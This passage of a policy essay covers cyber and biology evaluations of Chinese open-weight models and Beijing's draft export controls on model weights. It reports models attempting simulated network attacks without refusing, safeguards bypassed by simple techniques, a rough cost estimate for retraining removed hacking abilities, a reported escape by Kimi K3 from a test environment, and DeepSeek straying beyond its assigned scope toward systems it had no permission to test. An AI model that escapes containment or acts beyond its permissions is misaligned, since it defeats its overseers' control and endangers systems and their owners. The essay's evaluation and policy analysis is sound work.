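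CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers cannot get the models in the form it tested. GLM-5.2 looks weak compared with Mythos Preview without those safeguards, but most criminals have to choose between a closed model that may block them and an open one that may not. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals, though it refused most of a separate set of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to depend on how bad a request looks, and much hacking looks like ordinary security work.

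Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2's score in the table is slightly lower. K3's points came from the earlier stages, and it never reached the most serious one.

K3's single success in ten attempts at the simulated network attack is more worrying. Four closed models on public sale had already completed the attack, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The ability was therefore already available, and K3 is less reliable at it. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and anyone with the hardware can now run the model unobserved. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on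 its own once someone gives it access. Their simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company should be harder to attack.

K3 also outperformed older open models in private tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, found it much more reliable over long tasks than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of the firm's test suites. K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest set of challenges but didn't solve any of them.

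Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Anthropic reported a much smaller gap, with GLM-5.3 producing working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent.

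Both results could be right, because Anthropic measured attacks on individual flaws, while Irregular measured long operations that one mistake can ruin. AISI had already found that older open models lagged further behind on its simulated network than on short tasks. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits when an open one looks dangerous. Outsiders would need access to Mythos to check its comparison.

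GLM-5.3 may also have memorised some of its answers. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in Irregular's tests of finding flaws in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that has memorised old flaws can still help attackers, mainly against companies that haven't fixed them, but search engines and public databases of flaws already offer some of the same help.

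The tests suggest that each new Chinese release has given the public somewhat more dangerous capability than the last, and that unrestricted closed models can still do considerably more. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes AISI's warning that defenders "have a short window to prepare", and contrasts a "controllable frontier" with a "lawless openly diffused" one that is catching up. That contrast seems too simple, since hackers have also misused closed models in recorded attacks.

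### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. All the attacks recorded above were on computers, and the most relevant official result measures how willing models are to answer questions. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several other models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than the other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the American models, and in more detail.

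CAISI measured how many questions the models answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A long, confident and wrong answer would have counted against a model as much as a dangerous one. CAISI also didn't test whether the answers would help an untrained person do anything in a laboratory, or whether that person could have found the same information in a library. The result shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker than those of its American rivals, but not how much its release added to the danger.

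CAISI also left the models' own refusals in place. This makes little difference to its cyber scores, because GLM-5.2 hardly ever refused cyber tasks. In biology, users who remove the refusals may get more answers than CAISI did.

If Tencent's Yao Shunyu is right that models will soon cross a dangerous threshold in biology, these tests will need to change. Researchers would have to compare what novices can do with an open model to what other novices can do with only a closed model or a search engine. Such studies are slow and expensive, and a developer can publish its next model before they are finished.

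### The Chinese objection to the tests

Wang Shouyang's team told Global Times that commissioning security tests of Chinese open models and publicising the results is "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect". Wang said that Washington only has to leave companies unable to prove that their models are free of hidden backdoors, without having to prove that any model contains one.

That is a reasonable complaint about vague warnings of backdoors, because no company can show that its model has none. It works less well against the tests described here, which measure what a model can do when asked. American officials could use a high cyber score to frighten companies, but the official assessment of K3 found it far less capable at hacking than its American rivals, and CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models.

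Global Times' own example is a report by the American firm Frontier Security that K3 had got out of a test environment developed by the UK institute, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

Chinese researchers can check much of this themselves. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, and ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Wang works, could run the same tests on the same files and publish any disagreement. It could not repeat the tests that used CAISI's biology questions or openly malicious requests, which are private, nor could it test American models with their safeguards switched off.

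The misuse cases are harder to verify. CrowdStrike has published technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own networks, and Microsoft and Google have both found ARTEX in attacks they investigated themselves. This supports the claim that hackers are using the program, but most of the evidence that it used DeepSeek comes from transcripts that CrowdStrike holds. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and TeamT5 works in a country that Chinese hackers often target, so both have reasons to stress the threat.

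### What developers do before release

Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems and delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests. Tencent and Moonshot went further and reduced the cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson.

Of these measures, the warnings are the least affected by later changes to the model. If a bank fixes a weakness after hearing from Z.ai, modifying GLM-5.3 won't undo the fix. But Z.ai can only warn organisations about weaknesses it has found, and two weeks gives them little time to fix those.

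Trained refusals are the most vulnerable safeguard. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic said fairly simple techniques got past the model's safeguards, so its refusals may not need to be removed.

Tencent's and Moonshot's reductions should last longer, since restoring missing knowledge takes more skill than removing a refusal. It needn't take much computing power, though. Training a model of V3's size on another billion tokens takes

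6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP

or about 150 chip-hours, which would cost some $300 at the rent DeepSeek assumed for V3. The skill required would probably stop most petty criminals, but not a well-funded group like Vapor Panda.

A developer can also remove only so much from a model without spoiling it as a product. Kevin Xu argued on ChinaTalk that a model like Mythos stands out for its ability to carry out a project of 10, 20 or 50 steps over a long period. Irregular similarly praised K3 for keeping track of its progress and recovering when an approach failed. Customers want these skills for writing software, so Tencent and Moonshot have a strong reason to keep them. If someone then restored the specialised knowledge that a developer had removed, the model would still have these skills.

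Ding and Anderson's article gives no results from attempts to restore Hy4's or K3.1 Pro's missing abilities. Developers could try this themselves before release, with a budget like a serious attacker's, and publish what they found. Until someone does, nobody outside the companies can tell whether restoring the abilities would take a day or a year.

Even a perfect reduction in new models' hacking abilities would not affect the models already in circulation. An attacker who finds Hy4 unhelpful can go back to GLM-5.3. The reductions start to matter once new models would otherwise be clearly better at hacking than the old ones, so they could do more good in 2027 than they have so far. They would also have to become general practice, because one developer who left the abilities in would undo the work of the others. Alibaba avoided the problem by keeping the weights of its latest flagship private.

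### Open models in defence

The marginal-risk test should count the attacks that open models help to prevent. People's Daily and The Decoder both report that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the July break-in. A closed model's filters had blocked the company's investigators. An open model can also analyze attack logs on the victim's own machines, which matters when the logs contain passwords or customers' data.

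A November test suggests that open models can also find flaws well and cheaply. The Israeli company A Security built web applications, each with 14 planted flaws, so that no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. None of the five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, exceeded 86 per cent per run.

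DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though A Security left out several other costs of a full scan. The test included none of Anthropic's models, and the flaws planted in its small applications are probably much easier to find than those in Chrome. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned task more often than the other models. This is a nuisance for a security team, because an agent that strays may start testing systems it has no permission to touch.

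A charity or small town that could never have paid for a closed model can now spend a few dollars to check its website for security flaws with an open-weight one, and an attacker can run the same check. The owner has some advantages, because it can read the code, fix the flaws it finds and test again before anyone attacks. It loses those advantages if it never checks or has nobody to fix what it finds.

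After the Vapor Panda attacks, CrowdStrike gave organisations mostly routine advice, telling them to replace keys that might have leaked, install patches and monitor their servers. Changing its keys in 2022 would probably have helped the Greek organisation more than a better model. But routine work will not stop every attack of this kind. Microsoft says that another group with ties to China, using ARTEX, several times went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in its cloud systems in under three hours. A team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop such an attack, so it has good reason to run its own model overnight.

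## Beijing's draft export controls on its own model weights

Chinese developers have so far mostly decided for themselves which weights to publish. In Announcement 48, on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of the country's most advanced models. The ministries also promised automatic licences to developers who publish their weights openly. The rule could leave open release almost untouched or give Beijing the power to stop it, depending on how officials carry out that promise.

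### From the first talks to December

Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models, open and closed, since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In July Reuters reported on the Commerce Ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a 21 July Financial Times report that the ministry was also consulting chip companies.

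Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports that the Commerce Ministry has revised since 2001. Recent additions mostly involved rare earths, magnets and battery materials. ChinaTalk thinks China's dominance in these areas gives Beijing leverage over other countries. The ministry added algorithms in 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets (Bloomberg, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, The Straits Times, 2026).

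The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) still called the text a consultation draft, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. This includes exports that were already under way. Registering is not the same as getting permission. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("Revising the technology export catalogue, part one"), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), explains that registration lets the ministry keep track of exports and that the proposed bans and licences do not apply yet.

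ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision that came with such a system, and thinks Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license. Exporters use the form to report who will receive the technology and what the recipients will use it for. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download can't report either. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, and that question may be meant for open releases.

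Registration does not seem to have held up releases. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration, open-source release and overseas licensing"). But the account had good reason to reassure the industry, and officials may process registrations from two famous companies faster than one from an unknown start-up.

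### What would need a licence

The entry on advanced models would apply to any model that meets at least one of three tests when its developer exports it:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk's list of items that would need a licence includes finished weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs and methods for speeding up training and inference. A company that kept the weights in China could still need a licence to send a foreign partner the model's training code.

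The draft sets the same compute threshold as Washington's AI Diffusion rule. BIS repealed its own control on model weights in November, the same month Beijing finished consulting on the draft.

For now the compute test catches no published Chinese model, since estimates put the largest training runs at about a fifth of the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B helps to show why. As its name indicates, it has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only about 95 billion of them for each token. By the 6ND rule, it would reach the threshold only after training on

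10^26 ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.8 × 10^14 tokens

or about 12 times as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP would also occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. The large Chinese internet companies that received H200s got about 10,000 each. American chip controls may therefore be helping to keep Chinese models below one of Beijing's own thresholds.

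The parameter test covers the same Qwen model immediately. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, counts only four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters since mid-2024, but expects several companies' next releases to exceed that size. A developer could avoid the test by designing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

That would not help if the model met the ranking test, which is much vaguer. A note to the draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China and abroad, but names none. Their lists might rank models by overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, among other things. In ChinaTalk's view, a top-ten place on a single narrow measure could be enough.

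### The outright bans

Jincheng Tongda & Neal count 17 AI entries that would require licences and six that would ban exports. One ban covers AI that generates and disguises malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another covers high-performance agents for use in such systems. China would also ban the export of models trained on its "core data", the class of data it guards most closely.

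A separate entry would require a licence for models trained on "important data", which the internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Bloomberg's report combines this entry with the parameter test. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a memo by the law firm Akin, lists the two separately. Under that reading, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence regardless of its training data.

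Developers would be exempt from the entry on important data if such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data they used and they met several other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it. If officials count in tokens, the limit for a model trained on as much text as V3 would be 14.8 billion tokens. The other tests would still apply to an exempted model.

### Five ways to reach a foreign user

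In the Commerce Ministry's questions and answers on the draft, a spokesperson explained that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A model that meets one of the tests would therefore fall under different rules depending on how foreigners use it:

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | outside the controls |
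| Lightweight version on the user's own device | outside the controls |
| Open publication of the weights | licence, which the ministry promises to make automatic |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | licence, which may be automatic |
| Private copy on a foreign customer's servers | ordinary licence |

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, an exporter seeking an ordinary licence first applies to the local commerce bureau, before negotiating seriously with a foreign customer. The bureau has 30 working days to decide together with the local science and technology office. If they approve, the exporter can negotiate and sign a contract. It then applies for the licence itself, and the ministry has another 15 working days to decide. Not counting negotiations, the procedure could take nine weeks.

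For a bank in São Paulo, the easiest of these routes would be the API, but it would have to send its data to the developer. To get a private copy of an unpublished model, the bank would have to wait for Chinese officials to decide whether to allow it. The draft therefore favours selling access through an API over supplying copies of a model, and is hardest on foreign customers who want to keep their data private. If the developer had already published the weights, the bank could download them without approval, because the controls don't cover technology in the public domain.

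### Kimi K3, DeepSeek and a small Qwen

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it easily meets the parameter test. It doesn't reach 10^26 FLOP, but meeting one test is enough. However, the draft would not control its weights, because Moonshot has already published them. Any checkpoints and training code that Moonshot has kept private would still need a licence. The weights of a new model of the same size would also need one, though under the ministry's promise Moonshot could publish them with an automatic licence.

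It is harder to tell whether the controls would cover DeepSeek. ChinaTalk counts no DeepSeek model above 2 trillion parameters, and none reaches the compute threshold. If the company released a model like V4.1 Flash after the rule took effect, that model could well make the top ten on LiveBench, where V4.1 Flash nearly matched Anthropic, but it might fall far short in CAISI's private tests. DeepSeek could also rank highly for training efficiency, in which case the controls would apply because it had trained a good model with few chips.

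Akin notes that a model's rank is determined at the time of export. If a developer publishes a model's weights on the day it launches, the model has no users yet and cannot rank by worldwide use. If the developer first sells access through an API for six months, the model might become one of the ten most used in the world, and publishing the weights would then require a licence.

A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters is one five-hundredth of the size that triggers the parameter test. Even if Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the total would be

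6 × 4 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^13 ≈ 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP

or about a hundredth of the compute threshold. It would not make an overall top ten either, although it might lead a list of small models, and the draft doesn't rule such lists out. In practice a school in Nairobi could almost certainly go on downloading it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal see one uncertainty. Developers often make small models by compressing or distilling large ones, and the ministry has not explained exactly when the result counts as a lightweight version outside the controls.

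### What an automatic licence would change

The ministry promises that exports under automatic licences could essentially go ahead as soon as the developer reports them. If officials had no power to refuse, Moonshot could fill in a form and publish its next model the same day. The government would know a little more about releases, and foreign users would notice no difference.

But officials might be able to ask questions or demand a safety test first. Akin says the ministry has not released all the details of its easier procedures, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat them as an exemption before the final rules appear. The procedures also apply only to technologies that need licences, so they would not help a developer whose work falls under one of the bans.

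If open releases had to go through the ordinary procedure, the nine-week delay would lengthen the average lag reported by Epoch AI from four months to about six. But the procedure doesn't suit open releases, because a developer that publishes its weights has no foreign party to negotiate or sign a contract with. Officials would have to adapt it, which could make it slower or faster. Any delay would last only until someone outside China published an equally capable model.

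Even a purely formal licence requirement would be significant, because once publishing weights counts as a licensable export, the ministry could presumably tighten the terms later without first having to justify controlling open release. Beijing's draft goes further in this respect than Washington's AI Diffusion rule, which exempted published weights.

Chen Jing's point about irreversibility also applies to Beijing, so a control on weights has to come before publication. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to rush to release their largest models before the rule takes effect, because it would not cover models already published.

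### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba has already held back the weights of its latest flagship model. Most of the precautions that Ding and Anderson reported followed the October draft, so they may reflect the regulators' influence. Alibaba had also taken part in the ministry's talks before the announcement and may know more than outsiders about what officials want.

But the draft gave Alibaba little reason to keep the weights private. No licence requirement was in force, and the ministry proposed to license open releases automatically. If Yuyuan Tantian is right, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and published within a week.

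Commercial motives seem enough to explain why Alibaba would keep its strongest models closed. It sells cloud computing, and it had already kept some of them closed before the draft. In September it announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the smallest would take up 2.5 terabytes and need at least 32 Nvidia H100 chips to hold it. If Alibaba released the weights, very few foreign hospitals or universities could run such a model themselves, but rival cloud companies could, without paying for its training.

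The draft may still have made it easier for Alibaba to decide to keep the flagship's weights private. Alibaba can sell a closed model abroad through its API without applying for any of the proposed licences, and it avoids the risk that officials later regret a release they allowed. If Alibaba publishes the weights once it has a better model to sell, that would suggest it was mainly protecting its revenue. If it still keeps them private then, regulation becomes a more plausible explanation.

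### The Chinese defence

The ministry defends the controls mainly as "precise and limited". It says that most AI technologies would remain free to export and that it consulted the main companies before choosing the thresholds. It also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. This will matter because the limit is fixed at 2 trillion parameters, and if officials are slow to raise it, a rule for a handful of frontier models could soon cover ordinary ones.

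On the day of the announcement, Chinese analysts similarly argued in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that China used to import most of its advanced technology but now also exports it, and that routine catalogue updates prevent core technologies from leaking out. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

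The new registration system makes "routine" hard to accept. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance". But "limited" is fair for the current draft, because it does not restrict API access, the kind of access the US government cut off for many foreigners when it restricted Fable and Mythos in June.

The Global Times commentary *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* points out that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea also control exports of advanced technology. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only China does so. But if controlling important technology is normal practice, Chinese officials can't object to the American chip controls on principle, and have to argue that those controls are too broad or unfairly aimed at China.

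People's Daily has continued to praise openness. On 13 November, two days before the consultation closed, it ran a column by Cheng Zhenwei that cited DeepSeek's plan to publish DeepInfer. The draft's core technologies include methods for speeding up inference, so exporting similar software for a listed model might need a licence. ChinaTalk has raised the question of whether DeepSeek asked the ministry before announcing DeepInfer. The column and the draft are compatible if automatic licences work as promised, but a first refusal would make the column's praise of openness less convincing.

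### Why Beijing might want the controls

Beijing is easy to accuse of hypocrisy, because two ministries proposed export licences for China's own best models three months after Xi urged the world to encourage open source. The accusation is stronger against the rhetoric than against the draft, since Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promised to support open-source development in the same statement as the controls. Some of the narrower entries are still awkward. One would require licences for high-performing translation technology for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages, which fits badly with Yuyuan Tantian's complaint that the leading AI countries might neglect small languages.

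A second possibility is that Beijing wants leverage over Washington. Taiwan's United Daily News presented the draft as retaliation for the American chip controls. The HK01 commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* ("Whom do China's tighter export limits target?") supports the idea, arguing that the United States controls hardware, that China now leads in applications and advanced manufacturing, and that the new catalogue gives China comparable bargaining power. The ministry denies targeting any country.

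Withholding model weights would give Beijing less leverage than withholding rare earths. An American carmaker that runs out of magnets may have to stop its production line, but a start-up that can't get the next Qwen model can keep using the old one or pay for an American model. The start-ups that lobbied to keep Chinese models available would suffer, while OpenAI and Anthropic might gain customers. Withholding models would also hurt projects such as Singapore's Sea-Lion, and Beijing is trying to win over countries like Singapore.

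The controls might work better as a reward. The ministry promised extra help with technology exports for cooperation between members of China's AI organisation, WAICO. If officials issued ordinary licences slowly to non-members, governments that wanted a private copy of a Chinese model would have good reason to join. That would resemble the AI Diffusion rule, which gave America's allies easier terms.

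Protecting intellectual property explains more of the draft's wording. ChinaTalk classes the controls on advanced models mainly as intellectual property protection, although it quotes Xi saying in 2020 that such protection bears on national security. The HK01 commentary describes a shift from fearing foreign chokeholds to guarding China's own assets. A recent example was Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved to Singapore.

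Global Times' commentary makes the same complaint about the United States, saying that American limits on investment in Chinese AI have led some American funds to demand that the companies they back leave China. It says one leading video-generation company closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. Requiring licences for source code, checkpoints and changes of ownership is a sensible response to such departures. It is less clear why someone worried about losing technology would grant automatic licences to give the weights away. One possible reason is that an open release leaves the team, the training code and the next model in China, while a foreign takeover may remove all of them.

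The draft also contains real measures against proliferation. The ministry justifies the controls partly by the risk that non-state groups will obtain dangerous AI, and it proposes to ban exports of certain tools for malicious code. The same announcement would ban exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new abilities. BIS cited much the same dangers when it tried to control American weights. By proposing the bans, the ministry accepts that some capabilities should not be available to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the broadest Chinese claims for openness.

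The tests for advanced models are poorly designed for that purpose. A model with 2.1 trillion parameters would need a licence even if it could only write poetry. Z.ai has no model above 2 trillion parameters, yet in October its GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cyber index. A successor might need a licence because its specialised abilities meet the ranking test, or because it falls under a separate entry covering AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Even then, Z.ai could apply for an automatic licence to publish it. The ban on malicious-code technology might stop the release, but the published descriptions fit a purpose-built attack tool better than a general model that can also write exploits.
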